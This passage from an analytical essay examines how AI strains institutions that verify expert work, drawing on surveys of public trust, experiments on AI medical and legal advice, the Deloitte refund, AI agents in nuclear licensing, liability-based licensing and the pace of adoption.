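One argument that mathematics gains from AI proofs is that they establish new theorems. Mathematicians have proved many results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and those results no longer need the condition. OpenAI writes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its May result has already inspired further work. According to a summary by OpenAI (2026), Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, discussed with the company's chief research officer in March how AI could solve the many lesser-known problems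 that few people have time for. Andrew Sutherland, who helped check the Riemann proof, called it a victory for humanity.

A proof that nobody understands leaves mathematicians a great deal to do, so Romero goes too far in thinking that they are watching their field die. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, affects hundreds of papers that assumed it was true, and specialists must now work out how much faster computers could solve the problems in them. But this is not the work that attracted many people to mathematics, and the field has tended to reward being first to prove a theorem more than explaining it well. If a young researcher spent three years turning Alpöge's 17 million lines into a 100-page argument, number theorists would learn more from it than from most new theorems, but universities would have to decide whether it merited a permanent job.

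## What surveys and experiments show about public trust

Patients and legal clients usually can't check an AI's advice the way a mathematician can check its proof with a free program, so they have to decide whom to believe. Many Americans now take medical and legal problems to chatbots, although most trust neither the government nor companies to manage AI responsibly. Confidence in scientists is lower than it was in early 2020, but the fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In experiments, people often prefer AI advice when they don't know who wrote it, yet they think less of a doctor who admits to using AI.

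### Four kinds of trust

A headline about trust may refer to trust in AI, in one's own doctor or lawyer, in a whole profession, or in the bodies that regulate it. These can change separately. A woman might ask a chatbot about a rash, follow her own doctor's advice, suspect that doctors in general prescribe too much, and have no opinion of the state medical board. If the chatbot turned out to be right about the rash and her doctor wrong, she might trust that doctor less without her view of the profession or the board changing.

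Trust also differs from trustworthiness, which is how far a person or institution deserves to be relied on. Allensworth found that licensing boards often let dangerous doctors keep practising, so patients who learned of this would be right to trust the boards less. An advertising campaign might restore their trust without protecting them from those doctors. Opinion surveys do not measure how well an institution performs, so they cannot show on their own whether a fall in trust is a mistake.

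### Using AI without trusting it

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans' views of AI lean negative, even among younger adults. Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About 49% used chatbots, and 40% thought AI would harm society, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Of those surveyed, 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI, and 59% did not trust companies to manage it responsibly. These questions were about AI, so the answers are weak evidence of whether people trust a medical board to discipline doctors.

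In June, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults about health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% had used a chatbot for at least one of eight health-related reasons, and 25% had used one to diagnose symptoms. Among these users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% unhelpful. These ratings don't measure accuracy, since someone who gets a confident but wrong diagnosis may also find it helpful until their symptoms get worse.

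An earlier Pew survey, from October 2025, found that 22% of adults got health information from chatbots and 85% from health professionals, according to Salud America!'s *Where Do Americans Get Their Health Information?*. The difference between that 22% and June's 34% may be due more to the questions than to any change in habits. The October figures count people who used a source at least sometimes, while the June figure includes anyone who had ever used a chatbot for any of the eight reasons. People in the October survey considered health professionals more accurate than other sources, according to the survey report, *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026).

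Many people use chatbots for reasons that have little to do with trust. In the June survey, 28% of adults said they used them to get health information quickly, 22% because they were cheap or free, and 18% to ask about things they were uncomfortable discussing. Among adults more concerned than excited about AI, 21% still used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those more excited than concerned. Likewise, a plaintiff who uses a chatbot to write a lawsuit may trust lawyers more but be unable to afford one.

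People also judge AI differently depending on its task. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 39% of adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for loneliness, while 19% thought the opposite. For stress, the figures were much closer, at 29% and 22%. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) reports that in a separate national poll by Ohio State University's medical centre, the share of people open to AI as part of their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. AI improved greatly over those two years, so better performance does not automatically make people more willing to accept it.

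These surveys covered only the United States, and attitudes elsewhere may differ. They may also miss the least trusting people. Pew reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for the June survey, after accounting for people who declined to join its panel or later left it. Pew adjusts the results so that the sample resembles the population, but it cannot fully correct for distrust of institutions that run surveys.

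### Confidence in scientists fell before ChatGPT

Since 2016, Pew has asked Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The table combines figures from *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) with Pew's detailed results for medical scientists (Pew Research Center, 2026). The latest survey included 5,111 adults, about half of whom answered the question on medical scientists.

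| Survey | At least a fair amount of confidence in scientists | A great deal of confidence in medical scientists |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 87% | 43% |
| November 2020 | 84% | 40% |
| December 2021 | 77% | 29% |
| September 2022 | 77% | 30% |
| October 2023 | 73% | 25% |
| October 2024 | 76% | 30% |
| October 2025 | 77% | 29% |

Both measures were the same in October 2025 as in December 2021, 11 months before ChatGPT appeared. They dipped in 2023 and then recovered, while AI continued to improve. The figures are not evidence that AI lowered confidence, although something else could have offset such an effect.

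The pandemic and party politics explain the timing better. Between April 2020 and December 2021, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell by 22 percentage points, while Democrats' views barely changed. An influence on everyone, such as a new technology, would be unlikely to produce such a gap.

The change appears slightly later in the General Social Survey, another long-running survey. According to *The surprising truth about trust in science*, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community dropped sharply in 2022, as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. The share with at least some confidence had stayed above 80% for 50 years.

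Pew's wording also makes its question a poor test of AI's effect. Pew asks whether scientists act in the public's interest, which is mainly about their motives. A person could believe that AI does better research than any human and still be sure that scientists mean well. The question doesn't cover practising doctors either, since medical scientists are researchers.

### A later fall in confidence in health agencies

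Confidence in US health agencies fell after ChatGPT appeared. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, it dropped from 74–76% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 and 60–62% in February 2026, according to Partnership to End Addiction. The surveys measured confidence that the agencies give the public trustworthy health information, not confidence in how well they regulate drugs or devices.

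The same survey suggests a cause other than AI. In February 2026, two thirds of Americans had confidence in the career scientists at these agencies, but only 43% had confidence in the agencies' leaders. SSRS's *Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies Than Leaders* also reports that, on the subjects major professional associations specialize in, the 1,650 people surveyed had more confidence in the associations than in the agencies. If people had lost confidence in the agencies because AI knew more than the staff, confidence in the scientists would probably have fallen at least as much as confidence in the politically appointed leaders.

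The AMA is one of the associations people trust more than the agencies, which gives it an advantage when it argues with state officials over who should control medical AI.

None of these surveys links AI's performance to a fall in trust in professions or regulators. The 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey, comes closer. In the summary that Medical Discovery News reproduces, it lists "technological disruption" alongside economic anxiety and geopolitical tension as pressures that lead people to withdraw into familiar circles. But this is an interpretation of a general trend and doesn't single out AI. A direct test would show some participants, chosen at random, accurate evidence that AI outperforms doctors at a task, then ask all participants how much they trust their own doctor, doctors in general and the medical board.

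### Advice from an unknown source

Experiments can separate people's opinion of advice from their opinion of its source. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (NEJM AI, 2025), 300 participants rated answers to medical questions, some written by doctors on a health website and others by a language model. Physicians had sorted the AI answers into high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups.

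Participants could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. Something besides accuracy therefore affected their trust, perhaps the length or fluency of the writing.

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, tested legal advice on people living in the UK. They wrote 18 short cases about traffic, planning and property law, and got one answer to each from ChatGPT and one from a lawyer. Each participant saw half the cases with the AI's answer and half with the lawyer's, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Only some participants knew whether ChatGPT or a lawyer had written it.

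| Group | AI advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, first experiment (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source shown, first experiment (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Source hidden, second experiment (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People preferred the AI's advice to the lawyers' when they weren't told the source, and so did a second group of participants. When people were told, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The statistical evidence that being told caused this change was weak, and the second experiment did not compare people who were told with people who weren't. In a third experiment, 110 people could tell the AI's advice from the lawyers' more often than chance would predict, so some of those who preferred the AI's advice without being told its source may have guessed it.

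The experiment did not measure whether the advice was correct. In one case, a man asked about a ticket his father got under section 5 of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted the name and explained what the law supposedly said. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and added that the father's reason for leaving the scene might reduce the penalty. A reader who knows no traffic law might find ChatGPT's answer just as convincing.

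The lawyers were also at a disadvantage. Only three took part, they worked without pay, and the researchers had asked for brief answers. A lawyer meeting a client in person would ask questions and explain anything the client did not understand.

### The penalty for doctors who say they use AI

People seem less comfortable with AI when their own doctor uses it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors. The advertisements either did not mention AI or stated that the doctor used it for paperwork, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

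| What the advertisement said | Trustworthiness | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 3.88 | 3.61 |
| AI for paperwork | 3.66 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.61 | 3.15 |

Participants also rated doctors who used AI as less competent and less empathetic. Ratings fell even when doctors used it for paperwork, which might leave them more time for patients. The effects were fairly small. In a random pairing of one person from the first group with one from the group that read about AI diagnosis, the person from the first group would be more willing to book an appointment about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

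A follow-up study with more questions found a similar pattern. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) showed 1,030 US adults advertisements stating either that the doctor used AI for diagnosis and treatment or that the doctor never did. Participants told that the doctor used AI were less willing to book, follow the treatment plan or recommend the doctor, and more likely to want a second opinion. They also would not travel as far, wait as long or pay as much. The effect on payment was the weakest, explaining only about 1% of the variation in answers, compared with about 7% for willingness to book.

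The comparison was with doctors who promised never to use AI, so some of the gap may reflect approval of that promise rather than a penalty for using AI. The penalty was larger among participants under 45, although Pew found that adults under 50 are more likely than older people to use chatbots for health. Younger people may know more about AI's mistakes, or they may expect a doctor to offer something they cannot get from a chatbot at home. The researchers had not planned to compare age groups, so the age difference needs confirmation.

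Neither study observed what patients actually do. Survey respondents lose nothing by turning down a fictitious doctor, but a patient in pain may take the first appointment available. A clinic could test this by mentioning AI to a random half of the visitors to its booking page and comparing how many in each half make an appointment.

If the penalty carries over to real life, it gives doctors a reason not to tell patients they use AI. It could also lead patients to choose worse care, since clinicians in Nairobi made fewer errors when they had an AI tool. A law requiring disclosure would remove the advantage of staying silent, but patients would still need to know whether the tool works.

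### What would reassure patients

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine that an AI would diagnose their rash from a photograph. Each person chose between two hypothetical visits, six times over. The researchers varied the features of each visit at random, which let them estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose it:

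| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| AI trained on data representative of the US population | 11.9 |
| FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | 11.1 |
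| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

The first three rows compare the AI with one worse than a general practitioner. Performance had the largest effect, but a clinician's presence still mattered. If the effects simply add up, an AI as good as a general practitioner with a clinician in the room (37.5 points) would be slightly more attractive than one better than a specialist with no clinician (32.5). The researchers estimated the average effect of each feature separately, so they did not test that choice directly.

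Respondents could also take the AI's performance as fact, whereas real patients would have to trust whoever reported it. FDA approval may do less to build trust now than it did in December 2024, when the researchers ran the survey, because confidence in federal health agencies has since fallen.

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports another experiment, in which information about regulatory approval raised the odds that people would intend to use an AI device by 73%. That would raise a 50% chance to about 63%. People who read about approval had fewer doubts, but they were not significantly more likely to agree that they would trust the device's results. Expert endorsement and high accuracy did increase trust in the results. People may therefore see an approved device as safe enough to try even if they are not sure its results are right.

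People who don't know how well an AI performs tend to prefer a doctor working alone. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a survey of 524 US adults, 63% most trusted a diagnosis a physician made without AI. Another 27% preferred a physician's diagnosis followed by a second opinion from AI, and 8% preferred an AI diagnosis checked by a physician. More than nine in ten said it was at least very important to their trust that doctors be trained in AI's limitations and errors. The question did not say how accurate any of the three arrangements was, so the answers reflect people's assumptions and don't show how they would respond to good evidence.

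### Deloitte's refund in Australia

In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a government report on the system that penalises jobseekers. An academic had noticed that the report cited nonexistent research and contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model.

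Deloitte's refund to the government for faulty work does not show whether anyone trusted the firm less afterwards. A national opinion survey would probably miss any such change. Suppose 10% of Australians heard about the errors and a fifth of them lost trust in consultants. Overall trust would fall by two percentage points, but two surveys of 2,500 people each can differ by almost three points by chance. Surveying the officials who hire consultants about Deloitte and its competitors, before and after the refund, would be more likely to detect a change.

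It is also unclear whom people should have trusted less. The model generated the fake references, Deloitte did not catch them, and the government department published the report. Officials had good reason to doubt Deloitte's checks until the firm improved them. They would need evidence that other consulting firms checked no better to distrust them all.

### When a layperson should defer to an AI

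Even if an AI answers a certain kind of medical question correctly more often than doctors do, a patient who knows this still has to decide whether to believe its answer when she or her doctor disagrees. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares two positions that philosophers first developed for human experts.

Preemptionism is the view that an expert's judgement should replace a layperson's own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends it for human authorities. The main argument for it is that if the expert has a better track record than you, you will be right most often by always agreeing with the expert. Giving your own opinion some weight can help only if you can pick out the expert's mistakes, and a layperson usually can't.

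Lange extends preemptionism to AI in order to reject it. The patient may know something the AI does not, and its good record can tempt her to assume that it has already considered everything. An AI may also give no sign of hesitation when it is wrong, and a doctor who stops thinking through cases may lose the ability to notice errors. Lange would instead have people treat an AI's answer as strong evidence to weigh with the rest. They should normally defer to a reliable AI, but reconsider in four situations:

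- The question is outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The person has relevant information that the AI probably did not consider.

Whether overruling an AI improves accuracy depends on how well users can tell when they know something it doesn't. In an invented example, an AI answers 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. On 40 of them, the user knows something the AI doesn't, and she would get 32 right while the AI gets only 12. If she overrules it on just those 40, the total rises to 970. But if she also overrules it on 100 others because she wrongly thinks her case is special, and gets 70 right where the AI would have got 98, the total falls to 942, eight fewer than if she had always followed the AI.

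The Oxford experiment on health chatbots partly supports each side. Participants often knew things they had not told the chatbot, but many also passed over a correct diagnosis, the mistake preemptionists worry about.

In practice, the two views are closer than Lange suggests. Lange tells people to defer unless one of the four conditions applies, and some preemptionists also accept that evidence against a source can cancel its authority. The two views differ most over the fourth condition, because a strict preemptionist would not let the patient's own reasons count against a reliable AI. The patient could often avoid this problem by telling the AI what she knows and asking again, which Lange also recommends.

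Lange also argues that this approach would help experts keep their skills, because they would have to stay alert for exceptions. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt this, since the doctors may have lost skill even though they remained responsible for every examination.

Both views apply only once a person has good reason to think an AI is reliable, and the experiments suggest that laypeople cannot judge this from its answers. Lange thought that few AI systems would easily meet the standard, which requires sustained accuracy in a defined area, continuing checks, and a way for users to notice errors. AI has become much more capable since then, but a higher average score meets only part of that standard. A patient who asks about chest pain needs to know how often the version of the chatbot she is using misses a heart attack, and she has to rely on someone else to measure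 that.

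## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Patients and clients depend on institutions to check AI's work, and across the nine cases AI strains those institutions in four ways. Courts, journals and the US vulnerability database have more work to check. Medical boards, the FDA and the regulators of lawyers face AI that does licensed work outside their control. Passing an exam has become weaker evidence of ability. AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians could not.

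| Strain | Institution | Is AI the cause? | Response | Cost of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much to check | US federal courts | Probably the main cause of the rise in self-represented plaintiffs, but its share is unknown | Penalties for invented citations, limits on some litigants | Judges' time, with little effect on the total |
| Too much to check | NIST's vulnerability database | For much of the 2026 surge, but not for the backlog that began in 2024 | Priority for three groups of flaws | Users of specialised software may miss a serious flaw |
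| Too much to check | Journals and arXiv | Partly, but finding reviewers was getting harder before 2015 | More desk rejections, limits on authors | Harder entry for newcomers |
| Licensing body bypassed | Utah's medical board | AI made the product possible, but state officials left the board out | Doctors approve every renewal at first | Doctors' time |
| Licensing body bypassed | State medical licensing | Yes, though no state has yet passed the model bill | A company licence, or permission for single functions | Capped damages under the first, slower access under the second |
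| Licensing body bypassed | FDA | Yes for chatbots, no for the staff cuts | A discussion paper and a pilot | Public chatbots stay outside review |
| Licensing body bypassed | Regulators of lawyers | Yes, but unaffordable lawyers are an older problem | Leniency in some US states, an authorised AI firm in England | Weak protection for users of exempt software |
| Credential says less | ACCA and other examiners | ACCA's head blames AI, but its notice gives no figures | Exams in supervised halls | Long journeys for some students |
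| Experts outperformed | Mathematics | Yes | Computer checks, expert groups to explain results | Specialists' time, spent on problems that companies chose |

AI's role is easiest to establish where the software does the professional's work, and harder to establish for a queue, which also depends on budgets, staffing and how much work was already waiting.

Some of the harm may not show up in waiting times. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. Courts and journals that have kept their waiting times short could also be checking less carefully and making worse decisions.

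### Lovén's explanation

The broadest explanation for these strains comes from Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, an opinion article by a computing researcher at the University of Oulu in Finland. Many economists hold that AI makes prediction cheap and leaves human judgement scarce. Lovén replies that AI now supplies "competent-looking judgment" too, when it ranks job applicants, drafts a diagnosis or reviews a paper. Courts, journals and licensing bodies exist to produce judgements, so AI competes with them directly. Four other things then become scarce:

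- **Verified signal** is evidence that somebody has actually checked a claim.
- **Legitimacy** is the social authority that makes a judgement count.
- **Provenance** is a record of which model and which people produced it.
- **Integration capacity** is how much judgement an institution can hand to AI before people stop accepting its decisions.

Peer review and exams fit this account well, because fluent writing and correct answers used to take effort and no longer do. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) points out that the problem affects both sides of peer review, since reviewers can produce plausible reports as easily as authors produce papers. Checking takes up some of the time that AI saves. Achim cites a survey in which 46% of scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Many AI-assisted lawsuits also fit,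 since they cited more law than other lawsuits but judges dismissed them more often.

The vulnerability database fits the common pattern only in part. The false reports that curl received in 2025 only looked competent. Once most reports described real problems, the maintainers didn't have enough time to deal with them, and better verification would not have given them more.

Mathematics fits the pattern worst. Lean makes formal proofs easy to check, but understanding is still scarce among mathematicians, and it is not on Lovén's list. Naito's account of overload explicitly excludes work that a computer can check. It also excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because a hospital controls its own caseload. Utah's pilot is not a case of overload either, because Doctronic can only renew existing prescriptions. The medical board objected to losing its say, so that dispute is about legitimacy.

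Lovén's claim about legitimacy is hard to test. Lovén argues that institutions lose legitimacy when they issue decisions nobody has properly checked, and that they can become irrelevant while still appearing active. But surveys do not link the fall in confidence in scientists or health agencies to AI, and a loss that leaves an institution looking normal would be hard to detect or rule out. Integration capacity is easier to measure. Lovén suggests counting how many people choose a human-only service when they have the option. Utah could already do something similar, because patients can ask for a doctor at any point in Doctronic's interview.

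### When several fields change at once

AI gains in several fields are most dangerous when those fields need action from the same legislature, court or AI company at the same time. They are not necessarily worse than gains in one field. A surge in software flaws for NIST to process, for example, does not affect accountancy exams.

Suppose a legislative committee can deal with 20 bills a session and receives 12. By the queue formula given at the start, W = 1/(μ − λ), a bill takes an average of 0.125 sessions. Three extra bills about medical AI would raise that to 0.2. If law and cybersecurity each added three more in the same session, the committee would have 21 bills, one more than it can deal with, and its backlog would grow for as long as bills kept arriving at that rate. It could cope if each field's bills came in a different session. Real committees can ignore bills, but then the old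 rules stay in force.

A single law for every field may fit each one badly, though it could save legislators time. An essay in Lawfare notes that AI affects many sectors differently and that the law changes slowly. New York's chatbot bill originally applied one rule to doctors, lawyers and interior designers, and senators had to rewrite it.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislatures should do less and let judges adapt existing law case by case, because forecasts about technology are unreliable and an early law can end up serving the companies it was meant to control. But this would add work for courts that other fields also rely on. Federal judges already face many more self-represented plaintiffs, and one must decide whether Nippon's suit against OpenAI can proceed.

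A few companies supply the models used in many fields, so one fault could affect clinics, law firms and journals in the same week, though a correction could also reach them all. Publishing a model's weights would let outsiders look for faults, but Lovén warns that in practice only those with enough computing power could do it.

None of the nine cases documents strain in one field worsening strain in another. Simultaneous gains could plausibly cause this harm, but nobody has shown that they have. Institutions can also learn from fields where the problem arose earlier.

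Abramowicz (2026) argues that court procedure depends on what legal work costs and that judges should say so. They could then let more cases go to trial if AI made trials cheaper. Other institutions also have rules that depend on how much effort a task takes. A regulator, for example, can read every complaint partly because writing one used to take an evening. Regulators could look for such rules before the number of complaints rises.

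### Fees, quotas and triage

Patent offices have long charged extra for large submissions. The European Patent Office charges for each page beyond the thirty-fifth and each claim (a statement of what the patent covers) beyond the fifteenth. Naito reports that after the office introduced the claim fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims without giving up breadth of protection. But where offices charge for claims and hardly at all for length, applications have been getting longer for two decades. AI makes it even easier to rewrite a document to avoid an institution's fees.

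Quotas can run into legal trouble. In 2007 the US patent office limited each application to 25 claims as of right, but applicants challenged the rule in court and the office withdrew it in 2009. A quota per person also requires proof of identity, because otherwise people can get around it by opening new accounts.

Naito proposes a way to limit work without judging its content. An institution counts features such as pages and references, and divides each count by the median for past submissions to get x₁, x₂ and so on. The score is

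S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

where the weights w come from records of how long reviews took. If both weights are 1, a court filing with twice the usual pages and three times the usual exhibits scores 6. A short filing with three times the usual exhibits scores 3, because low counts cannot cancel high ones. Reviewers work a fixed number of hours. Anyone who exceeds the limits must spend their own time waiting for each extra submission, so that a rich company cannot simply pay a fee.

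This would protect reviewers from overload, but submitters could still face delays. If submissions kept growing, the institution would have to admit a shrinking share of them. A patient with a complicated injury and 300 pages of medical records would also get a high score, even though her complaint may be the one a regulator most needs to read. In most of Naito's simulations, the advantage disappeared if people learned to get around the rules within about six years.

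Triage, or sorting work by importance, avoids fees and quotas but needs a reliable early sign of what matters. NIST can check whether a flaw is in the catalogue of those attackers have already used, and a researcher can't change that by writing a better report. Prose quality is a much less reliable sign for a journal editor sorting papers, because better writing doesn't make the research more important.

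### Sandboxes and AI reviewers

A regulatory sandbox works better for overseeing a new product than for handling a large number of submissions. It lets officials watch one company closely, but every agreement takes staff time, and Utah's AI office has already asked the medical board to help with about 40 proposals. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses sandboxes for legal services, along with better case management and wider use of arbitration. Case management and arbitration would help a crowded court more than a sandbox would.

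AI reviewers could increase the amount of work an institution can check. Naito is sceptical of measures that help only once. If work grows by 30% a year, even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays overload by only 11.4 years. But AI keeps improving, and by Naito's formula, overload never arrives if checking capacity starts sufficient and grows as fast as the work. That could happen if AI did most of the checking, but probably not if a person had to approve every AI review.

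Research communities disagree on whether to allow AI in peer review. In computer architecture, the ISCA 2026 conference banned it, while ASPLOS 2026 allowed it if reviewers disclosed using it, according to *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026).

### AI agents in nuclear licensing

In *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) propose something more ambitious, which is to have AI agents question and answer one another in much of the exchange between the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and companies that want approval for new reactors. Companies must now answer the NRC's questions in formal rounds that typically take 60 to 90 days. NuScale Power's design drew more than 4,000 questions, and the application required over $500 million and two million hours of work.

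The company and the NRC would each have an agent with access to their own private files. The two sides would communicate only through signed messages, which a shared system would store permanently. If the NRC's agent sent a simple factual question, the company's agent would look up the answer and reply. If the replies revealed a serious gap, the NRC's agent would draft a formal request, which an official would have to sign before it took effect.

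The researchers, who work at two US national laboratories, tried this on a mock application for software that monitors a sodium purification system. Two rounds of questions about how the software detects faults took less than two minutes in total. In a second exchange, the company's agent disclosed that its test results had not been through an independent quality review. The NRC's agent drafted a formal request and stopped for human approval. The researchers built both sides and report how quickly the agents settled the questions, but they don't report error rates.

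Dave and colleagues used a model to estimate that, with AI, a full review would take 15 months instead of 42 and cost between $21 million and $44 million instead of $89 million. Most of the saving is on 2,280 questions classed as complex, which cost $68.4 million at 120 hours each and $250 an hour. In the middle scenario, AI replaces 72% of that labour, which reduces the cost to $19.6 million including computing. If it replaced only 36%, the same questions would cost $44.2 million. The researchers based these percentages partly on studies of consultants and programmers, whose work may be easier to automate than a reactor review.

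They also found that 95% of 1,236 NRC documents moved forward without waiting for something outside the review, and they infer that many questions are simple. But a question can move forward without such a wait and still need weeks of engineering. They themselves classify 64% of questions as complex or entirely new.

Another risk is that both sides might use the same AI model. Suppose the company's agent misreads a safety standard in 5% of its answers. If the NRC's agent independently missed 5% of those mistakes, 0.25% of all answers would be wrong and pass unnoticed. If it instead made half of the same misreadings and missed 5% of the rest, about 2.6% would, roughly ten times as many.

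The proposal requires agents to cite a source for binding technical claims, which would expose an invented source but not necessarily a misread one. Officials could watch every exchange, but routine answers would not need a signature, so a wrong answer might enter the record unread. Dave and colleagues warn that "a signed hallucination is a permanent hallucination". The proposal does not require the two sides to use different models, and doing so would help only somewhat, since models from different companies share some faults. The NRC could get a more independent check by running calculations through conventional engineering software. It could also plant known errors in mock applications to see how many its agent caught.

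### Liability as the thing a licence guarantees

A licence has traditionally certified its holder's own skill. Lovén suggests that if AI does most of the work, the licence could instead make its holder strictly liable for whatever they sign, including AI-produced work. Another option is a narrower licence for particular AI-assisted tasks, much as pilots need a separate rating for certain types of aircraft.

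A promise to pay for mistakes can also reveal skill, according to Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, starts from the problem that AI makes every professional's work look good, so clients cannot tell who would notice when the AI is wrong. In a simplified version of the model, the promise costs a professional, on average,

π(1 − ρ)θL

per case. Here π is how often the AI fails, ρ is the share of failures the professional catches, θ is the chance that the client can prove the fault, and L is the promised compensation.

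Suppose an AI fails in 10% of cases, and a professional who checks its work promises to pay the client $100,000 for any missed failure the client can prove. If clients can prove half of the missed failures, a professional who catches 90% of failures expects to pay $500 per case, while one who catches 40% expects to pay $3,000. If clients will pay $1,500 more per case for the promise, only the first professional can afford to make it, so clients can tell who is skilled without judging the work themselves.

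Contract law limits how well this works. A client who can prove only half of the faults needs compensation of twice the loss for each proven fault to break even on average. Courts in Britain and the United States can strike down such a sum as a penalty, and Bauer assumes that American courts will enforce no more than the loss itself. Bauer calculated that there was enough room for the signal in only two of ten combinations of occupation and common-law setting, British software development and British auditing. Elsewhere, professionals would do better to keep detailed records that make faults easier to prove. These results come from a model with estimated inputs, not from observations of clients and professionals.

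Insurance can weaken the signal too. If every doctor pays the same premium, the promise costs a careless doctor no more than a careful one. Cicero's proposed cap on damages would have a similar effect, because the companies that harmed the most patients would save the most money. Compensation comes only after an injury, so a state would still need some minimum test of competence.

Liability would not keep professionals' skills from fading either. Bauer calculates that to maintain the ability to catch AI's errors, radiologists would have to stay actively engaged in 92% of their work and software developers in 75%. The share rises as AI improves, because people in the model learn only when the AI fails. Real professionals can also practise on old or planted errors, so the true figures may be lower.

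### How much time slow adoption gives institutions

*AI as Normal Technology*, a paper by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that institutions may have more time to adapt than the release dates of new AI models suggest. The paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. A company has to turn a model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change their routines. New laws may also be necessary. AI does good or harm only when people use it, so governments can act at any of these stages.

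A guide published that September on their site, AI as Normal Technology, gave examples of how slow this can be. Almost a year after ChatGPT's reasoning models came out, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Malpractice law, professional codes and device regulation all discourage doctors from handing over decisions carelessly.

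Several cases support them. Utah's pilot started with a doctor approving every renewal, and the state has not announced a move to the next phase. Garfield needed eight months to win approval. Dominski and colleagues found no overall fall in employment in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Slow adoption gives an institution less protection against a flood of submissions, because the people who send them do not work there. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar point in *AI as Normal Technology* about criminals, who can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. The same is true of honest plaintiffs and security researchers, who can start using a chatbot immediately. A court or agency must choose a system, test it and train its staff before it can use AI to check their submissions, so slow adoption makes the problem worse.

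The time available to respond also varies widely. Self-represented lawsuits increased over several years, which gave courts some chance to adjust. Monthly disclosures of software flaws doubled within months, while NIST was still building its AI system. OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one day.

Narayanan and Kapoor also recognise that faster work may not produce better results. They argue that competitors in law and science can use AI to outdo one another without much benefit to society. Curl and colleagues describe how this happened when American lawsuits went digital. Lawyers used the mass of new documents to burden their opponents, when they could have used the change to cut costs. AI could likewise help one side write a longer complaint and the other a longer reply, and a judge would have to read both.

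Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect change to be slow because people and organisations set its pace, but write that institutions "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose". Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, adds that the whole framework could stop applying after a sudden break, such as AI that improves itself. Even without such a break, a court that takes three years to approve a citation-checking tool will have to check citations by hand until then.
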